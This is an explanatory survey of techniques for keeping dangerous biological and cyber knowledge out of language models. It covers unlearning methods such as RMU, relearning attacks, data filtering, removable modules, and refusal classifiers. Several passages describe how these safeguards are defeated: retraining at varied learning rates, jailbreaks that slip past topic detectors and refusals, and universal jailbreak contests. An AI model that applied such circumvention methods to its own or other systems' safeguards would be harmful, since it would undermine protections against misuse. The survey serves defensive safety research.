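An unlearning experiment usually needs two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous, and the retain set covers what it should keep. Researchers train the model to unlearn the first and preserve the second, then test it separately on each kind of knowledge.

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that guesses should score about 25%. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, reports that 1,273 of the questions are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

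WMDP tests knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step in the same process or one component of a cyberweapon, because publishing an exam on how to build weapons would help people build them. Experts wrote the questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed any that seemed too sensitive.

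Researchers usually test the model's other knowledge with MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from US history to medicine. Ideally, unlearning lowers the WMDP score to about 25% and leaves the MMLU score unchanged.

### RMU, the method from the 2024 paper

Li and colleagues also proposed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and researchers still compare new methods with it. As a model reads text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU makes the activations useless when the text is dangerous and leaves them alone otherwise.

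The researchers first choose a layer, set aside a frozen copy of the original model, and pick a random direction, u, which is a list of random numbers scaled to length one. They keep u fixed throughout. They then run the model on the forget set and train it with a penalty on the distance between its activations at the chosen layer and a point along u. A constant, c, sets how far along u the point is.

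Forget loss = average over tokens of ‖new activations − c × u‖²

The model also reads the retain set, and here training penalises any difference from the frozen copy.

Retain loss = average over tokens of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

Training adjusts the weights to make a weighted sum of the two as small as possible.

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

In an invented model with only two activations per token, suppose c × u is (6, 8). A token from a dangerous paper has activations of (2, 5), so its forget loss is 4² + 3² = 25, and training moves the activations towards (6, 8). A token from an encyclopedia article has activations of (1, 3). If the same change to the weights moves them to (1, 4), the retain loss is 1. With α set at 100, this adds 100 to the total loss, four times the forget loss, so training has to change the weights in ways that affect almost only the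 dangerous text.

The random direction has no meaning, so later layers can't use the numbers they receive, and the model's answers on the subject become incoherent. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers. They didn't try to erase chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
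|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

This was a big improvement over earlier methods. The one that worked best on biology lowered Zephyr's score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's MMLU score by seven points. Li and colleagues also attacked Yi-34B with an automated jailbreak, which extracted the answer from the original model in fewer than 50 steps but only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500. They tried this on just one question per subject, so it is weak evidence.

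Newer methods do slightly better on the same exams. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores. But one of its two test models was again Zephyr-7B, released in 2023, and the other was even smaller. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as Zephyr-7B.

Few results exist for larger models. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) ran 12 methods on four models, and RMU barely changed the largest, Qwen3-32B. The settings may just have needed adjusting, since RMU had worked on the similarly large Yi-34B. Still, the result suggests that developers can't assume a recipe that works on a small model will work on a large one.

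### Three things "removed" can mean

People say that a developer has removed a capability when they may mean any of three quite different things.

| Outcome | Where the knowledge is | What it takes to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not say it | In the weights, in working order | Getting past the refusal |
| The model cannot easily say it | In the weights, but scrambled or blocked | Some retraining, or taking away the block |
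| The model no longer contains it | Nowhere in the file | Teaching it again from scratch |

Only the last is erasure in the ordinary sense. A WMDP score near 25% doesn't show that a developer has erased a capability, and some of the best recent scores come from a method that erases nothing.

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) used a method called GUARD-IT to cut Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. The earlier method RMU did slightly worse on both, at 28.20% and 57.50%. GUARD-IT sorts the forget set into topics and compares each incoming prompt with them. If a prompt matches a topic closely enough, GUARD-IT steers the model's activations away from that topic as it answers. Other prompts go through the unmodified model.

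GUARD-IT doesn't change the model's weights, and Turani and colleagues say that anyone who has the model file can recover the original model. They designed GUARD-IT for hosted models, and it would be useless for an open-weight release, even though its benchmark score looks better than RMU's.

Even when a method does change the weights, the knowledge may still be recoverable. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, gave unlearned models a second try at the WMDP biology questions they had got wrong, with the first answer ruled out. Random guessing would get 50% right in total, a quarter on the first try and a third of the rest on the second. One Llama model had been unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), a standard method that trains a model to avoid the answers in the forget set. Its score rose from 25%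 to 70%, so it had clearly retained a good deal more knowledge than its first answers suggested.

After RMU, the same Llama model reached only 54%, close to guessing. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU left the model's knowledge in place but made it less able to change its answers. When they told it that its answer was wrong and asked again without ruling anything out, it changed the answer only 18% of the time, while the original model nearly always did.

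### How fast the knowledge comes back

Relearning is further training that brings back what unlearning removed. Anyone who has the weights can try it, so for an open-weight model, relearning matters more than any test the developer runs before release.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, used NPO to lower Zephyr-7B's biology score to 26%. Relearning for three passes through the training examples raised the score to 51%. In another test, which varied the number of examples, 60 were enough to raise it to 63%, roughly Zephyr's original score.

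The examples came from the forget set, so the attacker had some of the texts that the developer had tried to erase. That makes the attack easier than it might be in practice. But 60 examples can hardly contain the answers to most of 1,273 questions. Most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the training only made it usable again.

With BECON, a defence from Nguyen and colleagues, the model stayed at 26% after three epochs and rose to 36% with 60 examples. That is a large improvement, though the attack was short.

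Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough attack in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They tested ten earlier defences, nine that alter a finished model and one that filters the training data. For each defence, they retrained a protected version of Llama-3.1-8B at several learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and an attacker can choose it freely. Each of the ten models scored above 60% on WMDP biology at one or more of these rates.

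Results for TAR, a defence designed to resist tampering, show why tests should cover a range of settings. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model had reached only 31% after 510 training steps, but at every other rate it exceeded 60% within about 130 steps. A developer who tested only the lowest rate could have honestly reported that the defence worked.

At the learning rate that worked best for the attacker, the nine altered models took between 20 and 66 training steps to pass 60%. The unaltered Llama model started at 48% and took 10 steps. Since it also improved, part of the altered models' gain was ordinary learning, perhaps of the exam's format, and their final scores overstate how much old knowledge returned. The speed of their recovery is stronger evidence that they kept the knowledge, because a model that had lost the subject should need far more training than one that still had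 it, and these needed at most 56 more steps.

RMU's design may explain some of this. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. If the other layers still hold the information but receive scrambled input, a little training can unscramble that input. In Ataee and Triantafillou's test, the RMU-treated model's score on dangerous questions rose by 27 percentage points after modest retraining.

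A few methods in that test seemed to resist relearning almost completely. But Ataee and Triantafillou found that the models these methods produced had lost much of their ability to handle ordinary text and scored much lower on general knowledge. Preventing a model from relearning a dangerous capability is easy if the model doesn't have to be good at anything else.

### Making retraining slower

Since relearning is so quick, much recent research tries to slow it down. Rosati and colleagues explain how this could work with a standard result about training. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so the attacker has to take small ones. If L is the sharpest curvature, the safe step size is about 1/L, and the number of steps needed grows with L.

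Their own defence, SpecDef, makes L very large. It multiplies certain quantities inside the model by a large factor and cancels the effect elsewhere, so the model's answers barely change but further training goes wrong. When the factor was high enough, every standard training run they tried wrecked the model instead of restoring its knowledge.

They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can get around this defense. If the defender inflates the model's internal values to size M, an attacker willing to use a model k times larger can reduce them to the kth root of M.

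Inflation the attacker still faces = M^(1/k)

If M is 10,000, an attacker using a model twice as large faces an inflation of only 100, and one using a model four times as large faces 10. If the defender squares M to 100 million, the attacker needs a model eight times as large to get back to 10. Each time the defender squares M, the attacker only has to double the size of the model, which eventually gets expensive but doesn't make the defence secure. The proof applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that real security will need a different principle. They recommend SpecDef only where nobody is trying to defeat it, for example to stop a customer from undoing the safeguards by accident.

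SpecDef also slows all training, including harmless training. A hospital that downloaded an open model couldn't adapt it to its own records, and allowing such adaptation is one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

BECON is more selective, and a model with BECON could still learn most harmless tasks. It also has drawbacks, including a drop from 76% to 72% on one test of science questions. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues retrained a protected Llama-2 model on harmful instructions and found that it gave harmful answers 1% of the time after five epochs, 27% after 20 and 53% after 100. Models with two older defences, TAR and RepNoise, ended at 55% and 56%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful training but doesn't prevent it. Its good result on relearning was measured after only three epochs and might not have held up under a longer attack.

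Other 2026 papers report similar progress. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after RMU, and the model then recovers less of the erased knowledge on WMDP but loses a little general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that start from almost the same score, which is fairer than most comparisons, and its method still lets less knowledge return. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models on facts about invented authors and finds that the knowledge comes back under every method with enough training, and that the methods differ only in how much training this takes.

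A delay of this kind offers less protection for a published model than it seems to, because one skilled person can retrain the model and post the result for everyone else to use. The defence therefore has to hold against the most capable person who attacks it, not just the average user. A law that let developers publish any model with a low enough WMDP score would not account for this. The score would mean little unless the test were run after a serious attempt to retrain the model, with many different settings.

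### What a low score proves

There is some evidence that WMDP measures what it should. While writing it, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. So RMU also removed access to the more dangerous material, though nobody had trained the model on those questions.

The cybersecurity questions are less convincing. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated a sample of 128 and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge at all. Perfect erasure wouldn't change the model's answers to those 20, so the model should still score above the 25% expected from guessing. For the paper's model, which scored 58% before erasure, the right target was about 30%.

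The same calculation for Zephyr, which started at 44%, gives

(108 × 25% + 20 × 44%) ÷ 128 ≈ 28%

RMU's score of 28.2% was already as low as it should go on this estimate, so GUARD-IT's 26.5% isn't clearly an improvement. The lower score may even mean that GUARD-IT also blocked some harmless knowledge, although 128 questions are too few to be sure. Researchers who compete for the lowest WMDP score may by now be damaging their models unnecessarily.

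*SHRED* (2026) also found that the exam's cybersecurity questions poorly match the forget set, the texts that researchers use for unlearning. Only 46% of the correct cybersecurity answers shared even one significant word with these texts, compared with 93% in biology, and many of the cybersecurity matches were coincidences. A method that still brings the cybersecurity score down to chance must be removing knowledge well beyond the texts it trained on. The score doesn't show whether this broader removal is what the developer wants or collateral damage.

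The bigger limitation is that the test measures how well a model answers questions rather than how much harm it can do. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working weapon. A low score doesn't prove a model is safe either, since a search tool can supply the missing facts.

An agent that attacks software depends less on remembered facts than on reading unfamiliar code, trying things and noticing what works. Multiple-choice questions barely measure that skill. Erasing facts from a model probably matters more in biology, where much of the practical know-how is harder to find.

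### What else the model loses

MMLU scores make unlearning look almost harmless because they average over 57 subjects. If two subjects of equal size each fell by 30 points and the other 55 stayed the same, the average would drop by about one point, which is what Zephyr lost under RMU. Li and colleagues found that RMU left scores in college biology and computer science mostly intact but sharply lowered those in introductory virology and computer security.

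Part of the reason is the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts for it, but RMU worked better with general encyclopedia articles, because texts too close to the forget set retaught the model the dangerous material. General articles alone gave RMU no basis for distinguishing ordinary virology from dangerous virology.

Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the dangerous questions by 48% of its original level, and its accuracy in virology, college biology and computer security by 28%. Guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right, so these percentages understate both losses. Models reduced to guessing showed drops of about 55% and 59%. By that standard, RMU removed nearly nine tenths of the usable knowledge on the dangerous questions and nearly half of it in the neighbouring subjects.

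Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio gives a rough idea of how poorly targeted this erasure is. If we treat lost knowledge as a stand-in for blocked uses, the ratio is about 1.9 for people who ask about these neighbouring subjects, compared with 18 for the hypothetical filter in the earlier example. Nursing students and hospital security staff would lose the most, while someone who wants help with a tax return would notice no difference.

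### Why fragile removal can still help on a hosted model

Most of these failures require access to the weights, which users of a hosted model don't have. Li and colleagues therefore didn't design RMU to resist retraining, since a provider can apply unlearning just before putting the model online. Unlearning also helps against jailbreaks, because getting past a refusal is little use if the model can't produce the information.

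Losing knowledge of ordinary virology also matters less when the model is hosted. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider serve the altered model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. If the unlearning was a mistake, the provider can switch everyone back to the original.

Some providers let customers train a hosted model on their own data, which gives an attacker a limited way to retrain it. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples, 200 of them harmful. After this training, an ordinary Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 24% of malicious prompts, while one with BECON did so for 4%. Slowing an attacker down is much more useful here than with published weights, because the provider decides how long the training lasts and can inspect the data.

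Erasure also has to work when users can only chat with the model. Pan and Wang's second tries needed no access to the weights, so a hosted model that relied on NPO would still reveal quite a lot about the erased topic, while one that used RMU would hold up better. GUARD-IT has a different weakness, because it has to recognise a forbidden topic before it can act, and any question it misses goes to the unaltered model. In a test on invented authors, it caught 86% of the questions it should have, but only 74% when Turani and colleagues wrapped them in common jailbreaks.

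Keeping the original model for approved users also means guarding it, because a thief who stole it would have the capability without the retraining that the altered model would need.

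## Experiments on keeping a capability out of training

Unlearning is fragile mainly because the knowledge stays in the weights, so an alternative is to keep it out from the start. With data filtering, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Modular training uses that material but confines what the model learns from it to a part that can be removed afterwards. Both methods require someone to decide what is dangerous before an expensive training run begins.

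### Screening the training data

Language models train on hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers screen them automatically. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used two stages of screening to keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They first searched the documents for terms that rarely appear outside the subject. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the project, says in a blog post of the same name that the list had about 6,000 terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then judged whether each remaining document was about dangerous biology or merely used the same words. Because most documents skipped the classifier, it needed less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

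The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged, 8.42% of the main training data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that this filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A looser version used the classifier in the last phase of training and removed about 5% of that phase's documents instead of 9%.

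O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. The filtered models did no worse on general knowledge, reading and common sense. On dangerous biology they did about as well as guessing, at least when the test scored each answer separately. The researchers distrusted ordinary multiple choice because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. But the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on that exam, so there wasn't much knowledge to keep out.

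Anthropic got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and their model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on tests of harmless abilities didn't fall significantly.

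They also found that a classifier that does well in testing can do badly in use. Their most accurate one took too much compute to run on every document, so they tried combining it with a lighter one in a two-step filter. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because they had tested their classifiers on AI-written documents, which didn't resemble real ones closely enough.

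Filtering out whole documents can discard useful text, since one dangerous paragraph may sit in a long and useful article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained without the medical tokens was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. One token-filtered model answered a medical question by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell slightly.

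After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused about twice as many medical questions as an ordinary model did, so ignorance of a subject doesn't always stop a model from recognising what it should refuse. The document-filtered model was much worse at this, and refused unrelated requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Retraining a model that never learned

Filtering an open-weight model's training data is useful only if the effect survives changes people make after downloading the model. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the biology that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training, probably because retraining had to teach them virology rather than restore knowledge they already had.

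Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a ten-thousand-step attack costs about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable texts. Finding those texts may be the harder part, since O'Brien's team had a ready-made collection of more than 24,000 documents. The team also used a single learning rate. When Rosati and colleagues tried several, a model with filtered training data did score above 60% on WMDP biology.

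Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering documents. Their largest document-filtered model took 1.5 times as many tokens to retrain as one treated with RMU, though filtering individual tokens instead raised this to 13 times. The two studies used different subjects, models and unlearning methods, so it's still unclear how much harder filtering is to undo than unlearning.

A user who can supply the missing facts doesn't need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 abstracts of biology papers to produce questions that a non-expert could answer only by reading the abstract. When given the abstracts, models trained on filtered data and models trained on unfiltered data both did well. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous text much as RMU does, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood someone who both retrained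 the model and supplied the text. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, which often raised their scores on real biology.

They point out that a person with a search tool that can find the answer may not need the model. That's fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a long project, where the model could read hundreds of papers and work out which ones matter.

### Leaving viruses out of biological models

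Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can predict things such as how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights and have relied on filtering the training data as the main safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues describe two cases. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins, which made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins. Another team later trained Evo 2 on the kind of genomes that had been left out, which improved some of its dual-use abilities. But there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

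Maiwald's team, several of whom work at AISI, trained protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out the viral data made the models worse at viral proteins and had almost no effect on most tests with other proteins. At 650 million parameters, leaving out only the proteins of human-infecting viruses, about 0.1% of the data, had nearly two thirds of the effect of leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 5% of the data. But most of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses, and for some other families the largest model's mutation predictions barely changed.

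Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the relevant data is public. The models performed well on a virus family only after training on proteins from that family, which Maiwald and colleagues consider encouraging for proposals to control access to sensitive sequence data. They also warn that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and that nobody knows how to convert such scores into a level of danger.

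### A model with removable parts

Filtering gives every user a model that lacks the filtered knowledge, even a vaccine laboratory that needs virology. Training a second frontier model just for such users would cost far too much. In July 2026, researchers from AE Studio and Anthropic published a possible way around this problem, apparently the joint work that Amodei mentioned in his post on open weights.

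Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps that block as the core and adds four smaller blocks, or modules, each a tenth of its size. In the main experiment these were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a rare or proprietary kind of code. The blocks in a layer produce

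Output = core + a × virology + b × cybersecurity + c × nuclear physics + d × Lisp

where a, b, c and d are each 1 if the module is on and 0 if it's off.

During training, a label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. If the batch is about virology, the core and the virology module together predict the next token. Training always updates the module's weights, but updates the core's only half the time, so knowledge specific to virology tends to build up in the module. If the batch is general text, the core learns as usual. In a fifth of these general batches, the software also turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work well whether or not a module is on. After training, the developer can remove any subject by setting its module to zero.

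The model had 800 million parameters and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each special subject. Roland and colleagues compared five methods for producing the same five versions of the model, one with none of the special subjects and four with one subject each.

| Method | Training cost, relative to one ordinary model | What the developer has to run | Removed subjects after brief retraining |
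|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 5 times | Five models | Stay weak |
| Training a separate copy further on each subject | Same | Five models | Stay weak |
| Training a small add-on for each subject | Same | One model and four add-ons | Stay weak |
| GRAM | Same | One model with four modules | Stay weak |
| Unlearning after training | Same | Five models | Mostly return |

They scored each version with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the user is allowed to access and as low as possible for the others. In a preliminary test on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters in place of dangerous subjects, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept and filtering averaged 0.96.

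The small add-ons did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison, but unlike GRAM's modules, they interfered with one another when several were on at once. GRAM also worked better when half of the training data had no label: its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons. Filtering can't remove an unlabelled virology paper. In GRAM, once a module has specialised in virology, even unlabelled virology text seems to change mostly that module. Shilov and colleagues had seen the same effect in a forerunner of GRAM, which confined biology to removable parts of a much smaller model and made general training 6% less efficient.

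A ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, probably because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English. At seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. Both methods removed the subjects more thoroughly in larger models, which fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on those subjects. But Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

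Their retraining attack was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject (roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien's team used). They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the ability.

### From a limit on capability to a limit on access

A model with four modules that can each be switched on or off has 16 versions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* suggests leaving a module on for trusted deployments, such as a vetted biosecurity laboratory, and off for everyone else. As with unlearning on a hosted model, jailbreaks would have less to extract and mistakes would be easy to undo. This turns a limit on capability into a limit on access, which works only as well as the provider checks who its customers are. A developer who wants to publish the weights would have to delete the modules first.

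A provider could do something similar with a filtered model that it hosts. O'Brien and colleagues found a weakness in the open-book test, where a filtered model could still use facts that it read. They suggest making use of this by giving the model a database of the missing material only when it works for trusted users.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tried to avoid modular training by adapting two finished models with 1.7 billion parameters so that a provider could turn down particular parts for each user. They then searched for settings that suppressed biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Combining two restrictions mostly kept both in force, but settings that were harmless separately could damage the model's other abilities when combined. On questions not used in the search, suppression fell by at least half, and the cybersecurity setting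 raised the score it was supposed to lower. The method offers no protection against someone who can alter the weights.

### Facts separate more easily than skills

Most of these experiments remove a subject with its own vocabulary and literature. Hacking is harder to isolate because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

The results for GRAM's cybersecurity module don't show whether the two can be separated. The module learned from cybersecurity research papers, while the core learned from code in mainstream programming languages. Turning the module off removes much of what the model learned from those papers, but Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicts text, not whether it could still write an exploit. Lisp was probably an easy case, since it's rare and looks quite unlike most other languages.

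In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list the separation of offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. They conclude from earlier studies that filtering training data has the most lasting effect when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, and is much less effective for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering out hacking this way might mean removing all programming, which no developer is likely to do.

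Biology has a milder version of this problem. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons from the training data had fairly small effects. Filtering enough to make a real difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science, and Anthropic chose to rely on classifiers instead. Wei didn't publish the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were.

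*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes the overlap as a reason not to remove anything. It proposes putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence in the training text, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns to treat it differently. That might suit a hosted model, but in an open-weight model the knowledge would still be in the released weights, and retraining could presumably bring it out.

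### Larger models and the leading laboratories

The largest language models in these experiments have about 7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading open models. The studies of medical text, GRAM and viral proteins all found that filtering has more effect on larger models, which looks favourable. But they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the gap between the two can widen even if both improve as models get larger.

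Maiwald and colleagues scored the protein models' mutation predictions by how well they matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Filtering prevented nearly two thirds of the improvement, but the largest filtered model still scored higher on viral proteins than the smallest one. A safety rule therefore has to consider what the filtered model can do, regardless of how much filtering reduced the improvement.

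Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether these models need more extensive filtering, and note that a developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run. O'Brien, who helped lead the study that did most to promote filtering, worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies treat it as a robust solution. O'Brien expects that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

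Several leading laboratories report some filtering. According to OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model gpt-oss, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and they complain that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering that has little to do with weapons, removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future.

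Modular training is still at the research stage. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

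## Measurements of refusals and output classifiers

Restrictions on single answers, which Anthropic chose over heavier data filtering, produce far more data than research bans or export controls do, because popular models get millions of requests. But most published figures come from the companies that run the filters, and figures that look alike often measure different things.

### Three ways to withhold an answer

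A provider can train the model to refuse, have a safety classifier block the exchange, or send the request to a weaker model. Refusal needs no extra software, but jailbreaks can get past it.

A classifier is a safeguard that runs outside the model. After a researcher coaxed Claude Fable 5 into continuing despite its refusals, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that getting past refusals doesn't disable the classifiers, which it said provide the strongest protection against the worst uses.

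Fallback makes a classifier's mistakes less harmful. A nurse whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, though from a less capable model, and an attacker gets only what that model can provide. Fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Customers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal unless they turn fallback on, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

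### Judging the answer instead of the request

Companies used to train models mainly to recognise bad requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why OpenAI moved away from this. They gave the company's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although an answer to either would have been equally dangerous.

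OpenAI trained GPT-5 to keep its answers safe whatever the request looked like. During training, one automatic grader scored each answer's safety from 0 to 1, and another scored its helpfulness on the same scale.

Reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to official safety standards might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the other two. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative when the model can't do what the user asked.

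OpenAI changed its written policy to match. The model should now refuse mainly when an answer would make harm materially easier to commit. For example, it may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but may not give instructions. Stated intent still matters, so the model should refuse even a general question from someone who announces a plan to blow up a building.

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 was also a better model in general, the researchers trained a second pair of models that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old method's. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old method's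 in 30%.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from the automatic graders' scale, which scores a bare refusal lowest and a refusal with safety advice higher. If reviewers still judge about one answer in ten unsafe, the method may be adequate for questions about car theft but not about pathogens. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

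### From a written list to a classifier

For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic adds classifiers trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. (This is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's values.) A list for chemical weapons might allow high-school chemistry and the properties of household products, but forbid purifying restricted chemicals. The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

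A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers for every category on the list. Software rephrases and translates them and adds known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The researchers also include plenty of ordinary harmless text and train a smaller language model to tell the two apart. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When the company wants to block something new, it edits the list and repeats the process.

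Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for use in a product.

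The next version had a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. On a test about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. A version that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so widening the list of forbidden subjects blocked many more harmless requests than the 0.38 figure suggests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak in a later public contest.

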